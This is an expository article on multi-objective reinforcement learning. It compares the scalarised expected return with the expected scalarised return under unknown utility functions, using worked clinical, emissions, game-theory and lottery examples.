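# Expected scalarised return and return distributions in multi-objective reinforcement learning with an unknown utility function

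## Decisions with several objectives and a user whose preferences are not yet known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more numerical reward over time. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks whose objectives conflict. For example, a reservoir operator wants hydropower and irrigation water but no floods, and a patient wants a treatment that is both effective and bearable. The agent receives a separate reward for each objective, and somebody has to judge how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. A utility function records that judgement by turning a list of scores into a single number. A user can apply it to the result of each run and then average (the expected scalarised return), or average the results first and then apply it (the scalarised expected return). Often nobody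 knows the function while the agent is learning, so researchers ask whether, for each course of action, the agent must learn only the average result for each objective or the probability of every combination of results.

### The decision process

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, written as ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, R⟩ in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021). A small example with invented numbers illustrates the symbols. A doctor treats a patient for two months and picks a drug at the start of each month. The two objectives, efficacy and comfort, come from an example in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023).

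- S is the set of states. The patient is new, responding or not responding, and after the second month the treatment ends.
- A is the set of actions: the strong drug or the mild drug.
- T is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state for every state and action; half of all new patients, say, respond to the strong drug. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means.
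- μ gives the probability of each starting state. Here every patient starts as new.
- R is the reward function. It returns a vector with one number per objective. A first month on the strong drug earns (4, 1) if the patient responds, meaning 4 for efficacy and 1 for comfort, and (1, 1) if not.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one month later counts for 90% of its size.

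An ordinary, single-objective Markov decision process has the same parts, except that its reward is one number.

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. One such policy starts every patient on the strong drug, keeps responders on it and switches the others to the mild drug. Suppose that in the second month the responders again score 4 for efficacy, and one in five of them tolerates the strong drug well and scores 4 for comfort, while the rest score 1. The patients who switched score 1 for efficacy, and three in five of them score 4 for comfort, while the rest score 1.

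### The return vector and its distribution

The return vector is the discounted sum of the reward vectors in one run of a policy:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) note in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that tasks that stop after a fixed number of steps usually omit the discount, so γ can be 1 here. A patient who responds and then tolerates the drug well collects (4, 1) + (4, 4) = (8, 5). The next patient, under the same policy, may fail to respond, feel unwell on the mild drug too, and end with (2, 2). Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, therefore define the return of a policy as a random variable, from which each run draws one value.

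The return distribution is the joint probability distribution of that random vector. For the doctor's policy, it has four outcomes, shown in the inner cells of this table.

| | Comfort 5 | Comfort 2 | Efficacy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficacy 8** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Efficacy 2** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **Comfort alone** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For instance, the 0.10 in the top left cell is the proportion of patients who respond (0.5) multiplied by the proportion of those responders who feel well (0.2). The row totals give the marginal distribution of efficacy, and the column totals give the marginal distribution of comfort. A marginal distribution describes the return on one objective alone, so it doesn't show how the objectives are related. In this table they are negatively correlated, since comfort is high for 20% of the patients with high efficacy and 60% of those with low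 efficacy. Someone who knew only the marginals and assumed that efficacy and comfort were independent would calculate the chance of a good result on both as 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, twice the true figure.

The mean return vector is the expectation of the return vector over runs, V = E[G]. We can compute it from the marginal distribution of each objective's return. Mean efficacy is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 and mean comfort is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, so V = (5, 3.2). Much of the literature calls this vector the "value" of the policy.

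### Utility functions

With one objective, any two policies can be compared by their average returns. With several objectives, returns are vectors, which are only partially ordered. If one treatment has higher efficacy and another has higher comfort, these values alone do not determine which is better. A utility function u makes the treatments comparable by assigning one number to every vector.

The simplest utility function is linear, u(v) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, with positive weights that sum to 1. In clinical statistics, Zhong and Wang (2026) use this form in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* to estimate treatment rules from two outcomes, efficacy and toxicity. They infer each patient's weights from answers to a questionnaire. A patient with a weight of 0.75 on efficacy cares three times as much about efficacy as about toxicity, whatever the level of either.

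That last property is often unrealistic. A little more comfort may matter a great deal to someone who already feels miserable but not to someone who feels fine. Non-linear functions can express this. Röpke and colleagues use the product u(v) = v₁ × v₂ for a patient who wants a balance. The results (8, 2) and (5, 5) have the same equally weighted sum, 5, but their products are 16 and 25. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use the smaller of the two scores, which rates the same results at 2 and 5. A user may also insist on a minimum for each objective, as in an example from *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021). A patient who requires comfort of at least 3 would reject (8, 2), and would still reject it if its efficacy were higher. No fixed pair of positive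 weights reproduces that.

Nearly all the theory assumes that utility increases in every objective. In the strict version, raising one score without lowering another always raises utility. In the weak version, such a change never lowers utility. A weighted sum with positive weights is strictly increasing. The product is strictly increasing only when all scores are positive. The smaller of two scores is only weakly increasing, since going from (5, 2) to (6, 2) leaves it at 2. Roijers and colleagues call the strict assumption "quite a minimal constraint" and find it hard to think of a natural reward that violates it. The designer must still code each objective so that more is better, which is why the case above scores comfort and not side effects. Roijers and colleagues add that without any such assumption, an agent could not discard any policy before knowing the user's preferences.

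### Learning first, choosing later

If the utility function u is known before training, the agent can search for the single policy that suits it best. When u is unknown, the work has three phases. In the learning phase, the agent explores the task and produces a set of policies, each of which might be the best for some user. In the selection phase, the user's preferences determine which policy is chosen from the set. In the execution phase, a person, such as a doctor, or a machine carries out that policy.

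Sometimes the utility function becomes explicit by the time a policy must be selected. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that must trade travel time against pollution, where the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes daily. Computing a new plan each morning may be infeasible, but a set computed in advance can contain a suitable plan for every price. In other cases the function never becomes explicit, and the user looks at the options and picks one, which the literature calls decision support. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) write in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that the user typically sees the mean return vector of each policy. They warn that policies with nearly identical vectors can behave quite differently. In their example, two submarines collect treasures of similar value in similar time, but one goes left and the other goes right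 into possibly riskier waters.

Many current systems represent the set with a single neural network rather than an explicit list. The network takes the preference weights as an extra input, as Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. During training the program samples many weight vectors, and afterwards the user enters the weights that apply and gets the matching behaviour. This approach assumes linear utility.

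In medicine, the most obvious obstacle to asking users for their preferences beforehand is that the users are future patients. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, point out that a weighted sum requires somebody to declare, for example, that one unit of effectiveness is worth three units of side effects. Even if a panel could agree on such a rate, future patients will each have their own, and nobody can know those rates when the trial collects its data. Laber and colleagues therefore ask clinicians only how large a difference in each outcome is clinically significant. Their method recommends one treatment if it is significantly better on one outcome and not significantly worse on the other. Otherwise, it returns both treatments and leaves the choice to the clinician and patient.

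Preferences also change. Zhong and Wang describe a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures and gives up driving to keep a clear head at university, then reverses that choice after moving to the suburbs. Some preferences are also hard to quantify at all. Roijers and colleagues give the examples of a new train line that spoils a beautiful view and decisions by committees whose members want different things. They also note, drawing on decision analysis, that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. An agent that learns before the user's preferences are known can present those alternatives to the user.

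A serious objection to these methods comes from the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. On that view, an engineer should combine the objectives into one reward and train an ordinary agent. Roijers and colleagues reply that combining them already requires the utility function, which is unknown. In practice, engineers guess some weights, watch the behaviour, and adjust until it looks acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues object that this leaves decisions about other people's priorities with the engineers, who can only partly predict how changing the reward will change the behaviour. Doubling the reward for power output, for example, need not double the power. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a device that should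 engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study got acceptable results with one hand-made reward, and the later one found better policies by trying several utility functions. Two studies of one device are thin evidence for how much guessing worsens results in general, but they do show that engineers can settle for an acceptable policy when better ones exist.

### The Pareto front and the convex hull

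An agent that does not know u can still throw some policies away. Suppose the clinic allows four policies, with these mean return vectors.

| Policy | Mean efficacy | Mean comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Always strong | 6 | 2 |
| Strong, then mild for non-responders | 5 | 3.2 |
| Strong, then mild for responders | 4.5 | 3 |
| Always mild | 2 | 8 |

One policy Pareto-dominates another if its mean return vector is at least as high in every objective and strictly higher in at least one. Switching the non-responders to the mild drug dominates switching the responders, since 5 exceeds 4.5 and 3.2 exceeds 3. This is the only case of dominance in the table. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other allowed policy Pareto-dominates, which here is every policy except the one that switches responders. (Mone and colleagues call this set the Pareto set and use "Pareto front" for the policies' mean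 return vectors.) A user who applies any strictly increasing utility function to the mean return vectors will never want a policy outside the front.

The convex hull is smaller. It contains the policies whose mean return vector gives the highest weighted sum for at least one choice of positive weights. Let w be the weight on efficacy. Then "always strong" scores 2 + 4w and "always mild" scores 8 − 6w; the two meet at w = 0.6, where both score 4.4. Above 0.6 the strong drug wins and below it the mild one does. The policy that switches non-responders scores 3.2 + 1.8w, which at w = 0.6 is 4.28, its closest approach to the winner. It is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull. (In geometry the convex hull of a set of points also includes points on its lower side. Multi-objective researchers keep only those that are best for some weights.)

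Röpke and colleagues instead define the hull through mixtures: a policy belongs to it if no weighted average of other policies' mean return vectors Pareto-dominates its own. For a finite list of policies, this gives the same hull. If a clinic put a random 75% of its patients on "always strong" and the rest on "always mild", its average return would be (5, 3.5), which beats the (5, 3.2) from switching non-responders. Whether such a mixture is a real option depends on the task. Roijers and colleagues remark that choosing a patient's treatment at random may be inappropriate. If the clinic forbids it, no other policy beats switching non-responders on both objectives.

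A user may well prefer that policy. For example, a user who judges mean return vectors by their smaller entry rates it at 3.2 and each of the two hull policies at 2. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with a mining company that can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The convex hull may contain only the two single-mineral sites. An owner who still prefers the third site, perhaps to keep different clients supplied, has a non-linear utility function, even if nobody has written it down.

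## Utility of the average return and average utility of the return

Under the policy of switching non-responders, patients score (8, 5), (8, 2), (2, 5) or (2, 2), with probabilities 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. A user whose utility is the smaller of the two scores can value this policy in two ways. If the user averages the scores first, the mean return vector is (5, 3.2), which no patient gets, and its utility is 3.2. If the user applies the same utility function to each patient first, the four results are worth 5, 2, 2 and 2, and their average is 2.3.

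### The two formulas

To scalarise a vector is to turn it into a single number. The scalarised expected return (SER) of a policy averages first and scalarises second:

SER = u(E[G]) = u(E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …])

The expected scalarised return (ESR) scalarises first and averages second:

ESR = E[u(G)] = E[u(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)]

In both formulas the expectation covers everything that can vary between runs: the starting state, the transitions and any random choices by the policy.

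For a given utility function, SER depends only on the policy's mean return vector, while ESR can also depend on how the objectives vary together. If utility is the product of the two scores, the doctor's policy has an SER of 5 × 3.2 = 16 and an ESR of 0.10 × 40 + 0.40 × 16 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.20 × 4 = 14.2. With this utility function, ESR minus SER equals the covariance of the two scores, which is −1.8 here. If efficacy and comfort had the same marginal distributions but were independent, both criteria would give 16.

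### Where the distinction comes from

The survey by Roijers and colleagues, first published in 2013, introduced the two names in its suggestions for future work. Averaging returns before applying the utility function was already standard practice, which Mertens and colleagues trace to work by White in 1982.

The survey illustrates the difference with a small task. The agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to state B or state C with equal probability, and the second always leads to state D. The agent then stays in that state and collects the same reward at every step, which is (3, 0) in B, (0, 3) in C and (1, 1) in D. With γ = 0.5, the discount weights from the second step onwards add up to 1, so the return vectors equal these rewards. Other values of γ between 0 and 1 change the numbers but not the rankings. The utility function is the product of the two scores.

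| Action | Return vector | Mean return vector | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0) or (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0 |
| Second | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SER favours the first action, although every single run of it has a utility of zero. ESR favours the second.

At the time, Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used ESR. Eight years later, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues still described ESR as badly understudied in reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a 2019 survey by Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, reports that most research on multi-objective planning and learning uses SER.

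Game theorists, by contrast, have mostly used ESR. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. A theorist applies each player's utility function to every cell in a table of payoff vectors, which gives an ordinary game with one number per player, and averages only afterwards, when players randomise. Few papers in either field stated which criterion they used or why. In game theory the omission did little harm, because most of the analysis assumed linear utility, for which the two criteria agree.

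Games with unknown utility functions are an exception. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) points out that the solution concepts for such games are often based on SER. One of them is the Pareto–Nash equilibrium. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an equilibrium in which no player can change policy alone and obtain a mean return vector that Pareto-dominates the current one.

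With non-linear utility, the choice of criterion can decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has one under ESR, because the game reduces to an ordinary one. Under SER a finite game may have none, as a counterexample from Rădulescu and colleagues shows. Two players each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same payoff vector. Its entries always sum to 4, and it ranges from (4, 0) when both go left to (0, 4) when both go right. The first player's utility is the sum of the squared entries, which is highest when they are unequal, while the second player's is their product, which is highest when they are equal. Whatever the first player does, the second can bring the mean payoff to (2, 2), and the first can then always gain by making the mean entries unequal. Under ESR, the same game has an equilibrium in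 which the second player always plays middle and the first tosses a coin between left and right, so each play yields (3, 1) or (1, 3).

### Linear utility

For a weighted sum with weights w₁ and w₂, the two criteria always give the same number:

ESR = E[w₁G₁ + w₂G₂] = w₁E[G₁] + w₂E[G₂] = u(E[G]) = SER

The second step uses the linearity of expectation, which holds even if the objectives are correlated. The same argument works for any number of objectives. For example, with equal weights, the doctor's policy scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 4.1 under SER. Under ESR, its four outcomes have utilities of 6.5, 5, 3.5 and 2, and their expected value is also 4.1.

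The two criteria agree in every task only if u is linear, up to an added constant. SER gives the same value to a random return and to a guaranteed return equal to its mean. ESR does the same only if E[u(G)] = u(E[G]) for every distribution of G. If G is x with probability p and y otherwise, this condition becomes u(px + (1 − p)y) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y). It must hold for every p, so u must follow a straight line between any two points.

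SER and ESR also coincide for any utility function if neither the environment nor the policy is random. Every run then ends with the same return vector, which is therefore the mean.

### What Jensen's inequality settles

A function is concave if its value at a weighted average of two points is never below the weighted average of its values at those points. It is convex if it is never above. Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to whole distributions:

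- If u is concave, ESR ≤ SER.
- If u is convex, ESR ≥ SER.

The proof for the concave case uses the linear case. Let m be the mean return vector. Because u is concave, some affine function ℓ (a linear function plus a constant) equals u at m and is nowhere below u. Therefore E[u(G)] ≤ E[ℓ(G)] = ℓ(m) = u(m). The convex case follows from the same argument with the inequalities reversed.

The smaller of two scores is a concave function, and the doctor's policy has a lower ESR (2.3) than SER (3.2), consistent with Jensen's inequality. The sum of squares, u(v) = v₁² + v₂², is convex, and the policy has a higher ESR (46.4) than SER (35.24). The product is neither concave nor convex, so Jensen's inequality does not apply, and ESR can be higher or lower than SER depending on the sign of the covariance of the two scores.

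Jensen's inequality doesn't determine which policy a user should pick, because it compares two values of one policy and the user has to compare different policies by one criterion. The difference between SER and ESR varies from policy to policy, and it tends to be larger when the returns are more spread out. If the utility in the example by Roijers and colleagues is the smaller score instead of the product, the first action has an SER of 1.5 and an ESR of 0, while the second has 1 for both. Both actions satisfy the inequality, but the ranking reverses because switching from SER to ESR lowers the first action's value by 1.5, which is more than its lead of 0.5. Rădulescu and colleagues make a similar point about games, where the inequality relates the two values but does not guarantee that the equilibria stay the same.

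The inequality settles some comparisons. If u is concave and the ESR of policy A is higher than the SER of policy B, then A is better under both criteria, since ESR(B) ≤ SER(B) < ESR(A) ≤ SER(A).

### A choice between two lotteries

In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes and colleagues give an example with a convex utility function in which the lottery with the higher utility of the average return has the lower average utility. A decision maker with utility u(x) = x₁² + x₂² chooses between two lotteries. Lottery 1 pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. Lottery 2 pays (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1.

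Under SER, the decision maker first computes the mean return vectors and then their utilities.

- Lottery 1: 0.5 × (4, 3) + 0.5 × (2, 3) = (3, 3), and 3² + 3² = 18.
- Lottery 2: 0.9 × (1, 3) + 0.1 × (10, 2) = (1.9, 2.9), and 1.9² + 2.9² = 3.61 + 8.41 = 12.02.

Under ESR, the decision maker first computes the utility of each outcome and then averages.

- Lottery 1: the outcomes are worth 4² + 3² = 25 and 2² + 3² = 13, and 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 13 = 19.
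- Lottery 2: the outcomes are worth 1² + 3² = 10 and 10² + 2² = 104, and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 104 = 19.4.

So lottery 1 is better under SER, by 18 to 12.02, and lottery 2 is better under ESR, by 19.4 to 19. ESR is higher than SER for both lotteries, as Jensen's inequality implies, but the difference is only 1 for lottery 1 and 7.38 for lottery 2. With this utility function, the difference equals the sum of the variances of the two scores. Almost all of the 7.38 comes from the first score of lottery 2, which is usually 1 and occasionally 10.

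Lottery 2 wins only narrowly under ESR. If the chance of (10, 2) were 9.5% instead of 10%, lottery 2 would be worth about 18.9 and lottery 1 would win under both criteria. The SER preference is much more robust, because lottery 1 has the higher mean return in both objectives, so any user with an increasing utility function would choose it under SER. An agent that kept only the Pareto front of mean return vectors would discard lottery 2.

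### Applying the utility function at every step

A user can also apply the utility function earlier still, to the reward vector of each step, and then add up the results. Mertens and colleagues call this the "returns of scalarised rewards":

E[u(r₀) + γu(r₁) + γ²u(r₂) + …]

They note that this is the default in single-objective reinforcement learning, so ordinary algorithms can maximise it directly. These algorithms generally cannot maximise ESR directly when the utility function is non-linear, because the Bellman equation they rely on no longer holds.

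This third criterion agrees with the other two if u is linear, but otherwise all three can disagree. Suppose the clinic has three treatments that last two months, with γ = 1 and the product as the utility function (the numbers are again invented).

- The *alternating* treatment earns (4, 0) in the first month and (0, 4) in the second.
- The *steady* treatment earns (1, 1) in both months.
- The *all-or-nothing* treatment earns (5, 0) in both months for half of the patients and (0, 5) in both months for the other half.

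| Treatment | Return vector | SER | ESR | Sum of monthly utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | (4, 4) | 16 | **16** | 0 |
| Steady | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | **2** |
| All-or-nothing | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | **25** | 0 | 0 |

A different treatment is best under each criterion. Under the monthly sum, a treatment must provide some efficacy and some comfort in the same month, and only the steady treatment does. Under ESR, a good month for comfort can make up for a bad one for the same patient. Under SER, one patient's comfort can also make up for another patient's lack of it.

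Mertens and colleagues compared all three criteria in a simulation where a company assigns three employees to three toxic tasks every day for 30 days. An employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity, reduced in proportion to the employee's skill, plus noise. Harm follows an S-shaped curve centred on a dose of 25 per day or 400 per month. The agent that optimised daily utility mostly kept employees on the tasks that matched their skill. Without the noise, the most skilled employee would get 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is under the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over the month. The ESR agent rotated the employees and kept everyone's monthly total near 400, though some daily doses exceeded 25. The SER agent protected the two more skilled employees at the expense of the third.

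This experiment shows less about the criteria than the clinic example does. The SER and ESR agents used the same curve, but the third agent needed a daily one. Each criterion also had its own learning algorithm, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms, and there were only three random seeds per experiment. Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

### The same question in robust optimisation

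The same choice of order arises in robust multi-objective optimisation, where a designer chooses some inputs, and factors outside the designer's control help determine a vector of outcomes. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, find that most methods in this field combine scalarisation with what they call robustification, which summarises the uncertain outcomes, for example by their mean, worst case or a quantile. A designer can "robustify then scalarise" or "scalarise then robustify". If the summary is the mean, the first order is SER and the second is ESR.

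In one of their examples the designer wants to be close to a target vector. Robustifying first minimises the distance between the target and the mean outcome, while scalarising first minimises the mean distance between the target and the outcome. Suppose the target is (5, 5). A design that yields (3, 7) or (7, 3) with equal probability has a mean exactly on target, but each outcome misses by about 2.8. A design that always yields (4, 4) misses by about 1.4. The first order of operations selects the first design and the second order selects the second. (Unlike the utility functions above, this one is not increasing, since it penalises results that exceed the target.)

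The order can be irrelevant when the summary is not the mean. Tu and colleagues show that the order makes no difference for worst cases if the designer scalarises with a scaled version of the smaller-score function, because taking the minimum over objectives and the minimum over scenarios gives the same result in either order. In the doctor's example, the worst efficacy and the worst comfort are both 2, so the smaller is 2. Taking the smaller score in each of the four outcomes first gives 5, 2, 2 and 2, and the worst of these is also 2. Tu and colleagues prove a similar result for quantiles, given a suitable definition of a quantile for vectors.

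If the designer uses worst cases instead of averages, the two calculations can give different results even when utility is linear. For example, if a design yields either (8, 2) or (2, 8) and utility is the sum of the two scores, the worst score on each objective is 2, so the utility of the worst scores is 4. But both outcomes have a utility of 10, so the worst utility is 10.

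## When a user should care about single runs and when about averages

The usual rule is to choose ESR if the policy will run once and SER if it will run many times. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) illustrates this rule in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* with a patient who may get only one chance to choose a treatment and a commuter who follows a navigation system's advice every day for years.

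Roijers and colleagues originally set a stricter rule, under which SER applies only if the policy runs many times and the return accumulates across runs, for example because the same person benefits from all of them. If each run serves a different person, they recommend ESR, however many runs there are. Rădulescu and colleagues likewise require both repeated runs and a user whose utility depends on the average return. In robust optimisation, Tu and colleagues similarly distinguish designs used many times for their aggregate performance from designs that must perform well on each use.

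The second condition is easy to overlook. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) chooses between ESR and SER by how many times the policy runs. It classes the search for a good neural network design as an ESR problem because the search runs only once, and traffic light control as an SER problem because the policy runs many times. But the number of runs does not settle the traffic case, because it is the same for a city council and a driver who care about different things. A council that wants low average delays and low average emissions has a utility function over averages, while a driver who misses a flight after one very long queue gains nothing from other drivers' short queues.

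### A yearly limit and a daily fine

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* uses a power plant to illustrate the choice between SER and ESR. If the regulator limits emissions over a year, Hayes and colleagues recommend SER, because clean days can make up for dirty ones. They recommend ESR if the regulator instead fines the plant for each day its emissions exceed a limit.

Suppose, for example, that the yearly limit is 36,500 tonnes, or 100 tonnes a day on average, and the alternative rule is a fine for each day above 120 tonnes. The operator can choose between two plans that generate the same electricity. The steady plan emits 99 tonnes every day. The variable plan emits 60 or 130 tonnes with equal probability, independently each day, for an average of 95. Under the yearly limit, the variable plan emits less on average and breaks the limit in only about three years out of a thousand. Under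 the daily rule, the operator pays a fine on about half of all days with the variable plan and never with the steady one. The plant runs 365 days a year in either case, but the rule determines whether the operator's utility depends on the yearly total or on each day's emissions.

Even with a yearly limit, SER is an approximation. Suppose the variable plan emits either 64 or 134 tonnes a day and averages 99, the same as the steady plan. SER then gives both plans the same value, but the variable plan breaks the yearly limit in about 30% of years and the steady plan never does. The choice of criterion therefore also depends on what counts as a run, and an operator with a hard yearly limit should treat the year, not the day, as one run and apply ESR to the yearly total.

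The practical guide by Hayes and colleagues describes a commuter who could have either of two employers. A flexible employer accepts some late arrivals if the commuter is usually on time, which suits SER. A strict employer fines every late arrival, which suits ESR. The number of journeys is the same in both cases. Rodriguez-Soto's commuter, who wants a low average travel time, is a weaker example. Average travel time is linear in minutes, so SER and ESR agree if nothing else matters. They can differ only if the commuter values the average non-linearly, for example because the job is not worth having once the average journey exceeds an hour.

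### How many runs it takes

Röpke and colleagues use a choice between two treatments to show what can go wrong when a patient looks only at averages. Treatment A gives efficacy and comfort scores of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability. Treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). Utility is again the product of the two scores.

| Treatment | Mean return vector | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
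| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

A is better under SER and B is better under ESR. A patient who takes the treatment once should choose B, since A always ends with a score of zero on one objective.

Now suppose that the patient repeats the treatment N times and that utility attaches to the average of the N return vectors. If k of the runs under A give (1, 0), the average is (k/N, 1 − k/N), and its utility is (k/N)(1 − k/N). With independent runs, k/N has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4N), so the expected utility of A is

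E[k/N] − E[(k/N)²] = 1/2 − (1/4 + 1/(4N)) = 0.25(1 − 1/N).

B is worth 0.2025 for every N.

| Number of runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.225 | 0.2475 |
| **B** | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

B is better up to N = 5, and A is better from N = 6. With one run, the calculation gives the ESR values. As N grows, the value of A approaches its SER value of 0.25. Using the total instead of the average would multiply both values by N², so the ranking would not change.

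The result is different if the patient gets utility from each run separately and these utilities are added up. N runs of A then have a total utility of 0 and N runs of B have 0.2025N, so B is better for every N. The same holds for a doctor who treats a thousand different patients and wants the highest total of their utilities. ESR is still the right criterion there, even though the policy runs a thousand times.

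The switch at N = 6 also depends on the runs being independent, but a patient who reacts badly to a drug once will probably react badly again. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, the value of A falls to 0.25(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/N). For ρ of 0.19 or more, B is better however often the patient repeats the treatment. Roijers and colleagues give repeated use by the same person as a typical reason for SER, but bad results are also most likely to repeat in that situation.

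The number of runs matters in a related model, the general-utility Markov decision process, where the objective can be any function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Earlier work found that the standard formulation for tasks of fixed length implicitly assumes infinitely many runs. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the number of runs also matters in tasks that never end, although earlier work had suggested it would not.

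### The independence axiom

Decision theory offers a more general argument for ESR. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which a person's choices between lotteries amount to maximising expected utility. A lottery here is any probability distribution over outcomes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates the four conditions in a reinforcement learning setting:

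- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: the value of a lottery changes smoothly as its probabilities change.

Preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. A policy's return distribution is a lottery over return vectors, so ESR is expected utility in this sense.

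SER satisfies completeness and transitivity because it gives every policy a number, and it satisfies continuity if the utility function is continuous. But it can violate independence. Suppose the utility function is the product of the two returns, X is a guaranteed (1, 0), and Y is a guaranteed (0, 1). Both have a utility of 0, so the user is indifferent between them. Under independence, replacing X with Y in a coin flip should make no difference, so a flip between X and Y should be as good as a flip between Y and Y, which is just Y. Under SER, the flip between X and Y has a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and a value of 0.25, so the user strictly prefers it to either X or Y, which violates independence.

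Other utility functions violate independence in the opposite direction. With the sum of squares, X and Y are each worth 1 under SER, and the coin flip is worth 0.5. SER satisfies independence in general only if the utility function ranks mean return vectors in the same order as some weighted sum.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying what an agent should achieve. It calls the ESR approach "inner" and the SER approach "outer" multi-objective reinforcement learning, after the position of the utility function relative to the expectation. Mertens and colleagues report that the outer approach can express every ranking of policies that the inner approach can. This result favours SER less than it first seems to, because the comparison lets the designer choose the rewards as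 well as the utility function. For example, the designer could define a separate objective for every possible transition between states. The mean return vector would then give the discounted frequency of each transition, which is enough to identify the behaviour of a policy that depends only on the current state.

Average efficacy and comfort scores are not enough to evaluate a policy under ESR. A coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same mean as a guaranteed (0.5, 0.5), so SER values them equally under any utility function. If utility is the product of the two scores, ESR values the coin flip at 0 and the guaranteed outcome at 0.25.

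### Long-run averages and fair chances

A defender of SER can reply that the axioms apply to whatever the user regards as the final outcome, which need not be the result of one run. If a user cares only about the long-run average, and a coin toss picks (1, 0) or (0, 1) in each run, the average settles at (0.5, 0.5). This is a certain outcome, different from both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the user can prefer it without violating independence. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay.

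This defence works only if the randomness averages out. If one coin flip fixes the result of all future runs, the long-run average will be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its utility will be zero. SER still gives 0.25, because it uses only the mean. Independent and perfectly correlated runs of treatment A differ in the same way.

SER can also be defended for a single decision when the objectives belong to different people. Hayes and colleagues point out in their practical guide that an altruistic agent can treat other people's interests as its objectives. Suppose two patients equally need the only free hospital bed, and the objectives are their benefits. Giving the bed to one of them yields (1, 0) or (0, 1), and tossing a coin for it yields a mean of (0.5, 0.5). Many people would find the coin toss fairer than giving the bed to the first patient. If utility is the product of the two benefits, SER values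 the coin toss at 0.25 and giving the bed to the first patient at 0, while ESR values both at 0. The hospital makes this decision once, so choosing a criterion by the number of runs would have led to ESR.

Hayes and colleagues describe Lorenz dominance, a way to compare such vectors for fairness. It sorts each vector's entries from lowest to highest and takes their cumulative sums, which are 0.5 and 1 for (0.5, 0.5), and 0 and 1 for (1, 0). The first pair of sums is higher in one place and equal in the other, so (0.5, 0.5) Lorenz-dominates (1, 0). They apply this test to mean return vectors, so it measures the fairness of people's prospects before anyone knows the result.

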